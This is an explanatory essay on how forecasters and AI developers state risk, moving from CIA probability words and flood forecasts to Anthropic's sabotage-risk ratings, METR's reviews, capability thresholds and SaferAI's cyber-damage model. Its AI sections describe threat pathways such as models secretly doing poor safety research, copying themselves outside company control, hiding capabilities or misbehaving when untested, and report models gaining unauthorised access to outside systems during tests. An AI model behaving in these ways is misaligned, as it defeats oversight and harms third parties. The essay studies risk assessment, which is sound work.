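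A CIA survey of the odds that analysts and policy officials attached to such phrases suggests that both sides had reasonable arguments. For "unlikely", both groups most often answered 20%, and about four in five people were within ten points of that. Agreement on "better than even chance" was about as high. People still disagreed about "serious possibility". Analysts most often took it to mean 60% and policy officials 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their own group's most common answer.

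A ten-point margin is wide for small risks. Both groups most often read "some slight chance" as 10%, and nearly four in five were within ten points of that, so answers of 1% and 20% both count as agreement.

### Learning from the last disaster

Case reports have a bias that the experiments avoided, because governments investigate disasters and seldom investigate forecasts that turned out well. Other towns on the Red River got the same kind of outlook in 1997, also without a margin of error, and the crest came within a foot or two of it nearly everywhere. Their officials could have misread the numbers in the same ways without anyone finding out. The same bias affects the L'Aquila case. If the chance of a large earthquake was below 1%, then more than 99 times in 100 no large earthquake would follow the officials' reassurance, and no court would examine it.

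A single case like the April 1997 Grand Forks flood can't show what would have happened with a better forecast. Officials who wanted a single number might have ignored probabilities for the crest, or used them and still lost part of the city. Morss (2008), in *The use of predictions in flood decision making*, compared Grand Forks with floods at Fort Collins, Colorado, and Pescadero Creek, California, and found that officials' past experience shaped how they used predictions. Three cases are stronger evidence than one, but they can't separate the effect of experience from other differences between the towns.

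Officials and forecasters also draw lessons from single cases, sometimes the wrong ones. In January 2000 a snowstorm surprised the eastern United States. When computer models showed a possible storm a week away in late February 2001, forecasters and officials were anxious not to miss another. Five days before the storm was due, a television forecaster in Philadelphia said 16 to 20 inches of snow were possible. Competitors felt pressure to name amounts too, and airlines cancelled flights before any storm had formed. The storm dropped 40 inches of snow on part of New Hampshire, but the big cities between New York and Washington escaped the worst of it. Private and media forecasters then criticised the Weather Service for overestimating the storm.

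## How AI developers and evaluators state risk now

In 1997 the Weather Service forecast a river height for Grand Forks without giving a probability. AI developers tend to argue at length about how likely a catastrophe is, then sum up the likelihood in a word or two rather than a number. Anthropic's practice is the easiest to follow because the company rated much the same danger four times between October 2025 and August 2026.

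### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic (2025) gave the first rating in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. The report assessed what the company called sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own takes misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic then rated newer models and changed how it described the danger.

| Date | Models | Danger | Pathways | Rating |
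|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes | 9 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A model uses its access in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, including by mistake | 8 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The same for "significantly harmful" outcomes, leaving out honest mistakes | 6 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
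| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to stop | 8 | "Low" |

Anthropic examined each pathway to disaster separately, including a model secretly doing poor safety research and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

The ratings are hard to compare over time because they don't describe quite the same event. A weather service would have the same trouble with its yearly probabilities if it kept redefining rain. Between February and April, Anthropic widened the outcome from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful" and stopped counting honest mistakes. It also left out two pathways that run through other organisations, because Mythos Preview was not on general release. The October list included a model leaking secrets to damage Anthropic, but the later lists do not. Anthropic felt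 least able to rule out that pathway, though it also thought it the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

None of the four ratings came with a period during which the harm might happen.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explained why the risk had risen. Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model the company had released, but it was much more capable, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic didn't say how much higher the risk was. If "very low" covered, say, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk could have grown a hundredfold and still been called "very low."

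Anthropic at first stated its confidence separately from its risk estimate. In the pilot it was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment and "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. The February 2026 risk report, which covered four dangers, separated the two most clearly. Anthropic rated sabotage and the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and automated research "very low". For novel weapons, it wrote "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

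Immediately below the four ratings, Anthropic summarized them all as "low". The evaluator METR likewise used both terms for the same risk. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees in the summary that the risk from Opus 4 is "low" and in the main text that it is "very low". Until August, then, "low" often meant "low or lower", so a reader who remembered only February's summary could easily have missed that August's "low" was an increase.

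### What the words stand for

Mowshowitz goes through the definitions section of the August report, which covers types of misalignment and harm, such as "severe", "known" and "pervasive". None of the terms he discusses is a probability word.

Anthropic comes closest to defining its probability terms in the February report, where it gives two examples. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work, and people closely checked what they did, it would consider sabotage with a very large impact "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior engineers with little oversight, it would consider such sabotage "highly plausible". These examples help readers see which circumstances would change the company's assessment, but two readers could agree on the circumstances and still assign probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

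Anthropic is more specific about the size of the impact. Its example of a very large impact is a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. To turn that into a risk, a reader needs to know how likely the catastrophe was to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure. Suppose the chance of sabotage on this scale is 1%. The sabotage risk would add 1 in 2,000 to the chance of catastrophe if that chance was already 10%, but only 1 in 200,000 if it was 0.1%.

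The February report also distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. An official deciding whether to restrict one company needs to know the marginal risk, while an official writing rules for all of them needs something closer to the absolute risk.

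### How the August rating was built

The August report has much more structure than the earlier ones. Anthropic divides misalignment that arises by accident into three kinds and applies its three-part formula (probability, expected harm, unmitigated share) to each. Known misalignment is a kind the company has reason to think exists, such as a model breaking rules to finish a task. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a wide range of situations, so tests would probably reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The section headings of Anthropic's report give a verbal rating for most of the terms:

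| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Chance that safeguards stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist; no rating for the harm if it does | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |

Words like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied, but assigning them numbers shows how wide a range of risk they allow. Anthropic has not adopted the IPCC's scale, but if it had, "very unlikely" would mean 0–10%. If "somewhat likely" means a little over half, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and safeguards fail to stop its harm would be at most about 5%. The risk of catastrophe also depends on how likely such a model would be to cause one, which has no rating. If that chance is 1 in 10, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 200.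 If it is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1 in 20,000.

Anthropic judges hidden pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" by combining four lines of evidence that each support a weaker rating. Taken separately, its experience with earlier models and its tests of these models' behaviour each lead it to "unlikely", while its experiments in deliberately training bad models and the way it trained these ones each lead it to "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. To use invented figures, four independent checks that each miss a dangerous model half the time would all miss it about 6% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can hide from all four, they would all miss it about 16% of the time.

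Much of the August case depends on models being unable to hide in this way. The first of its eight main claims is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were wrong, and it lists that possibility first among the case's limitations.

Based on these claims together, Anthropic judged the risk from the three kinds of misalignment to be "very low", but it published a rating of "low" because of the added uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. In February's format, the rating could have been "very low, but with increased uncertainty", which would have stated the estimate and the uncertainty separately.

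The total also could not be "very low" for a simpler reason. Anthropic counts deliberately engineered misalignment separately, and its eighth claim is that the risk from it is "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the total must then be at least "low", because a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. He agrees with the final rating, and thinks doubt about the whole argument would justify it even if he accepted every claim, but he objects to some of the steps. For example, he doesn't find the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment very reassuring, because a model might behave badly whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it.

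Anthropic could count the incidents behind the change. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of roughly 1 in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth case that the first scan had missed and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. That is a rate of 1 in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included a great many ordinary transcripts. The counts are sound, but the rate depends heavily on the reference class. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, which had wrongly connected a supposed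 simulation to the open internet, so neither rate is a good guide to how models behave elsewhere.

### The survey behind another "very low"

METR (2026) found that the February report's "very low" risk rating had the weakest support on automated research. Models able to do research by themselves could speed up a technical field so fast that they upset the balance of power, or models with dangerous goals of their own could do the research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating.

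Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its tests of what models can do alone, because its models had reached the top of them. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1 in a million had to choose the same answer, so the survey couldn't establish that this was very unlikely.

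Five employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result downwards. The survey's wording might also have biased the result downwards, since the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

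METR doubted whether employees could judge this well even with a better questionnaire. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them about 19% slower. Weather forecasters in Philadelphia learned calibration by comparing their forecasts with a rain gauge, but Anthropic's employees had no similar measurement to check their estimates against.

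Anthropic's argument also had a gap. It concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research, but METR thought partial automation could be dangerous too. Progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR based its own "very low" rating on other evidence. Its tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of work, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. An official who saw "very low" in both documents might take METR's agreement for an endorsement of Anthropic's reasoning.

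Anthropic gave the reviewers an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, as was also the case with METR's later review of the August report.

METR recommended adding an answer closer to "very low" and suggested "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which nearly puts a number on "very low". But that number applies to a model's ability rather than to the risk of a catastrophe, and most people would consider a 1% chance of a global catastrophe very high.

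METR defines its grades for problems in a report more clearly than either organisation defines "low". A "critical" problem makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A "significant" problem makes a claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to change it.

Brier would have recognised some of METR's other criticisms. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February, covers Opus 4.6 in more detail. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR complains that the company never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. METR also found few testable predictions about which long tasks the model could or couldn't do. Anthropic could have made such predictions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

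### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety policies on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the developer promises particular safeguards once a model can do it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to such harm. OpenAI promises safeguards before release for "High" models, and during development as well for "Critical" ones. A model can reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement by achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took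 in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. This threshold gives a precise figure for the speed of research, not a probability of harm.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without extra safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example from cyberattacks. The company also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests to get some warning before a model reaches a critical level.

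Like a forecast of "rain tomorrow", a threshold allows only two answers, that the model has reached it or that it hasn't. In doubtful cases, developers have taken precautions when they couldn't rule a capability out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

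This is a sensible way to treat small chances of enormous losses, much like the riverside hospital moving its patients when the chance of a flood is only 2%. Unlike the hospital's rule, though, the frameworks don't include a cut-off for how small a chance is acceptable. No test can reduce the chance of a hidden capability to zero, so a company that says it has ruled one out must have decided that the remaining chance was small enough.

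Thresholds also depend on tests that can still distinguish between models. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the company's thresholds and risk-reporting rules, reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The August report lists new wording for the thresholds on automated AI research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the weapons threshold has become narrower, because it now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act against an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. That might work well for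 a while, but the public would be relying on the company's judgement rather than on its threshold.

### Europe's Code and the International AI Safety Report

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter asks them to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format, and the Code's examples cover a wide range:

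- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix in words, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact;
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages for the probability and a range in euros for the damage.

Anthropic's "low" seems to fit the first format, which doesn't let a reader separate probability from severity. The second separates them but has the problem that Kent found with "serious possibility". Only the third would let an official use the cost-loss rule. All three are equally acceptable, so a developer has no particular reason to choose the most informative one.

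Europe's Code also asks developers to define risk tiers and state which they consider acceptable. They must define the tiers by what models can do, and may add numerical estimates of risk.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addresses governments, as the IPCC's reports do, but doesn't use a scale like the IPCC's. For loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, it describes possible scenarios and the relevant abilities that current systems have shown. It gives no probability for these scenarios and reports that experts disagree greatly about how likely they are.

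Attributing views to "some experts" is an honest way to describe a divided field, but it gives officials little to work with. The phrase could mean a handful of experts or nearly half, and someone who thinks a scenario implausible might put its chance at 1% or at 1 in a million. A table of how many contributing experts chose each probability level would show how much they disagreed without requiring them to resolve the disagreement.

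### Words, thresholds or numbers

Developers have good reasons for avoiding probabilities. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate. In its pilot, Anthropic explained that its staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". A published figure of 0.2% would have looked as well founded as a 20% chance of rain, which rests on decades of scored forecasts. Journalists and officials would have repeated it without the caveats, as people in Grand Forks repeated 49 feet. Kent's opponents would have had a stronger case for calling it bogus precision than they had against him.

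People can also act on thresholds without agreeing about the odds. A developer and a critic whose estimates of the risk of a biological attack differ a thousandfold may still agree that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon needs strong safeguards. Testers can look for that ability today, but nobody can observe a probability of catastrophe. After the L'Aquila earthquake, Jordan's commission similarly advised officials to decide in advance what would trigger each alert, though it wanted the triggers to be probabilities.

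The case for numerical risk tiers starts from the fact that a company requiring safeguards at one level of capability but not at a slightly lower one has judged the risk below that threshold acceptable, even if it has not written down a figure. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2024 that developers should use explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm to help set capability thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions, so they recommended that companies rely mostly on the capability thresholds day to day.

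Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be "extremely improbable", which they define as about one in a billion per flight hour. This numerical tier specifies an event, a period and a number, so engineers can check a design against it. Engineers also have failure rates for parts such as valves and wires, but AI developers have nothing comparable for a model's motives. People have begun to build numerical models of AI risk, but the inputs are still mostly judgement.

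The strongest reply to the developers is that using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the precision problem. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" implies that it can tell the two apart, and the headlines treated the change as a measurement. A company can also publish numbers without a consensus. Kent's colleagues had none, and the State Department would have learned more from the range of odds they had in mind than from the phrase they agreed on. In October 2025, Anthropic could have published the spread of its staff's estimates and the reasons they disagreed.

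A range that reflects experts' full uncertainty might be very wide, perhaps from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. An official with a threshold of 10% could still decide, like the warehouse owner by the river, because the whole range is below that threshold. An official with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would learn that the experts can't settle the question, and might decide to pay for better evidence first.

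## Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Attempts to put numbers on AI risk have gone furthest with cyberattacks, because criminals were extorting companies long before AI could help them and some of the damage is on record. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published two papers on modeling these risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains a method that is meant to produce claims of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y of damage a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

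Each of the nine scenarios specifies the attacker, the target and the method. In the simplest, a lone amateur gets into a company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. In the most demanding, a state's best hackers steal weapons designs from a defence contractor. Others cover ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large power networks. The researchers favoured attacks that were already common and in which they expected AI to help. For simplicity, they measured all harm in dollars, although attacks on infrastructure can also kill people.

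In every scenario, they estimated four quantities and multiplied them:

annual damage = (number of attackers) × (attacks per attacker per year) × (chance that an attack succeeds) × (damage per successful attack)

### Ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues published their full working for one scenario. A gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock them and not publish the copies.

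The researchers first estimated a baseline, the damage to expect if attackers had no useful AI. Nobody publishes a count of the relevant gangs, so they started from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They estimated that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 80 of those went after firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 of the 32 got in through software flaws. They based some of these estimates on surveys and others on guesses, and put the plausible range for the final count at 1 to 40 gangs.

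The researchers estimated the number of attacks per gang each year in three ways. They got 150 from the amount of work ten people can do, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay together. They settled on 200. The figure of 350 assumes that about 10% of attacks succeed, but their own estimate of the success rate was 6.4%. At that rate, the same records would imply about 550 attacks a year, above the 500 at the top of their range.

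The success rate is the product of nine steps, such as getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and finally encrypting the files (80%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, a fifth of it in ransom and the rest in recovery. The baseline is therefore:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked part of this against a recorded total. The scenario's 100 criminals would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the trade, perhaps 3,000 people, earned at the same rate per person, ransoms would total $600 million a year worldwide. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million for 2024. The two totals are close for a calculation with so many guesses in it, though the 3,000 is another guess and the comparison leaves out recovery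 costs.

### Adding AI to the estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers tied each quantity in the formula to one benchmark and asked experts, for example, how likely the gang would be to get in if it had an AI model that could solve every BountyBench task up to a given difficulty. Some quantities are only loosely related to their benchmark, since neither benchmark tests whether a model can negotiate a ransom.

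Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited agreed to take part in an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from specialists. For each question, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their differences online, in a session led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and answered every question again. Each expert gave about 50 estimates per round. One scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

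The researchers didn't have the resources to do that nine times, so they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. Both the human panel and the invented experts worked on the small-firm scenario. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the AI model's estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were as much as 70% lower.

Murray and colleagues gave detailed figures for the invented experts and showed the human panel's results mainly in charts. The table compares the baseline with the invented experts' most likely values. The last row is the product of the four rows above it, calculated the same way as the $102 million.

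| | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
| Annual damage | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |

Small increases in all four quantities multiply together, raising the damage to two and a half times the baseline with the AI of late 2025 and almost six times with the stronger AI.

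This multiplication leaves out the experts' ranges, so the researchers also ran a simulation. Each of its 100,000 runs picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from a curve fitted to that expert's best guess and range, and multiplied the values. With the AI of late 2025, the most common result was about $103 million a year, and 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every benchmark task, the most common result was about $196 million, and 90% fell between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

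The similarity between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the two figures measure different things. The baseline comes from multiplying most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided curve. The peak of such a curve is well below its average, just as the most common income in a country is well below the average income. The cost-loss rule requires the average.

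The average in turn depends heavily on the most pessimistic estimates. For the human panel, the average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results. The humans also expected AI to increase the damage much more than the invented experts did, sometimes over ten times as much. Only one scenario has estimates from both groups, and they differ greatly. The other eight have estimates only from the invented experts, which were the lower ones in the scenario with both.

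With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage, which is odd, since a skilled hacker can choose not to use an unhelpful tool. Murray and colleagues suggest that the invented experts expected AI tools to hinder such skilled attackers, and that these experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

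The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them so that critics could point to the specific number they dispute. This already works, since the published calculations let anyone find the inconsistency in the figure of 350 attacks a year. Readers could not find a similar error in the phrase "very unlikely" in a developer's risk report.

### Asking for the total instead

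Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether breaking the problem into steps was worthwhile. He suggested telling cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and asking them directly for the annual damage. He guessed that their answers would be more accurate, because experts estimating the total can allow for things that SaferAI's formula leaves out. The formula keeps defences fixed and treats its quantities as independent of one another. But if AI made ransomware very profitable, more gangs would take it up, and if losses soared, firms would spend more on defence and software makers could use the same AI to find flaws in their products before attackers did.

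SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a standard textbook on elicitation cites studies in favour of breaking questions up. Two experts who are asked for a total may also be picturing different attacks, so nobody can tell whether they disagree. And a total doesn't show a defender which step to block. But the researchers accepted that the formula can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other, and that multiplying the answers might lose any accuracy gained on the narrow questions.

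Roger was not persuaded by the point about agreement. He argued that if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, which the organisers chose, so their agreement on the steps hides the real uncertainty. He seems right, at least for an official who needs the total. A company deciding which weakness to fix first has more use for the steps. SaferAI's researchers said they would like to ask experts for both the steps and the total and use one to correct the other, but had lacked the time and money.

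Weather services settled disputes of this kind by scoring two methods on the same days. Doing the same for AI risk would first require measuring the damage. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that companies and governments want to act when AI adds seriously to cybercrime, but that nobody can judge whether the trigger should be a 10% rise or a doubling without knowing how much cybercrime there is now. The data are poor. Murray and colleagues found figures for the average ransom paid that ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, depending on the year and the security company reporting them. The average reported by one of those companies, Sophos, halved between 2024 and 2025. A 10% rise caused by AI would not be detectable in such records, and even a doubling could be mistaken for an ordinary bad year.

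The SaferAI method's simulated range of damage with the AI of late 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Most outcomes would fall within it, which makes the forecast hard to test. The method's best claim to be testable is that a tenfold rise in damage would be hard to miss, so a forecast of one followed by a year with no visible change would force a review.

### Panels on extinction

Researchers studying the risk of human extinction have mostly asked for the total risk, as Roger recommends. The most thorough attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various catastrophes and were paid for persuading one another.

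In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart.

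Months of argument changed few minds. In a follow-up study, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to differences in general outlook that go well beyond AI. If so, more discussion of AI would not have brought the two groups much closer.

Nobody can reward a forecaster for being right about extinction, so the organisers paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, for instance on the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption because there is little evidence about extinction to work on. They think the second has failed since the results came out, because anyone in a new tournament can start from the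 published medians. If a later panel agrees more closely, it may be only because its members had read about the first one.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the tournament's short-range questions that have come due. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to the long-run risk they had forecast. An official therefore can't use the scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

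Another of the institute's studies, also from 2025, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect AI to do that before 2030, but testers found that an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. The specialists thought that checking orders for synthetic DNA and protecting AI models better against misuse would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

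These questions are more useful than a single total because they contain a condition that somebody can check. The specialists were wrong about when AI would pass the test, and by their own estimates the annual risk was already five times as high as they had supposed. Passing the test gives no evidence about whether 1.5% is the right figure for a world with such AI.

### Forecasts that have come due

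The specialists' mistake about timing was common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to 18 months.

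Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, a writer on AI, it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he also underestimated progress. He had forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September.

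A few forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo were all grading their own work, but against published numbers that anyone can look up.

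Most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Whether this means the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too low depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose one forecaster thought in 2022 that there was a 10% chance of extremely capable AI by 2100, and a 4% chance that such AI would cause extinction. The product is 0.4%. If recent progress persuades this forecaster that extremely capable AI is 90% likely, the estimate should rise to 3.6%. Suppose another forecaster already thought such AI was 90% likely, but that it had less than half a per cent chance of causing extinction. This forecaster's estimate was also about 0.4%, and fast progress should hardly change it.

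The two estimates look the same to readers. If a panel published both parts of each estimate, readers could see which forecasters had turned out to be wrong over the last few years. They could also see how much of the disagreement is about the second part, the chance of disaster once such AI exists, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it can also reduce some kinds of harm because software makers and hospitals get better AI too. In the SaferAI scenarios, stronger AI raises the damage partly because the formula doesn't include any improvement in defenses. Errors in forecasting AI capabilities are therefore a good reason to revisit estimates of harm, especially those that assumed dangerous abilities were years away. But they don't show how much the estimates should change or, in some cases, in which direction.

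### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. They know of only three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

One way to estimate AI risk is to count similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the result may vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is informative about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people and whether its makers would lose control of it.

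A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, they know how the frequency falls as the size rises, and they can work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. Together these give a probability for an event nobody has observed. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical object, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions, companies and governments, for which nobody has comparable equations.

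The remaining basis for estimates of AI risk is the judgement of people with good forecasting records. Critics argue that accuracy scores change little when a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks, and that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who go into AI research tend to believe that AI will change the world, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Unlike forecasts of extinction, election forecasts would reveal such a bias after a few votes.

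Their last argument is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and shouldn't base the restriction on a disputed belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download would seriously burden some companies and researchers. Telling them that a panel's median estimate of the risk was 3% doesn't explain the ban if nobody on the panel can show where the 3% came from.

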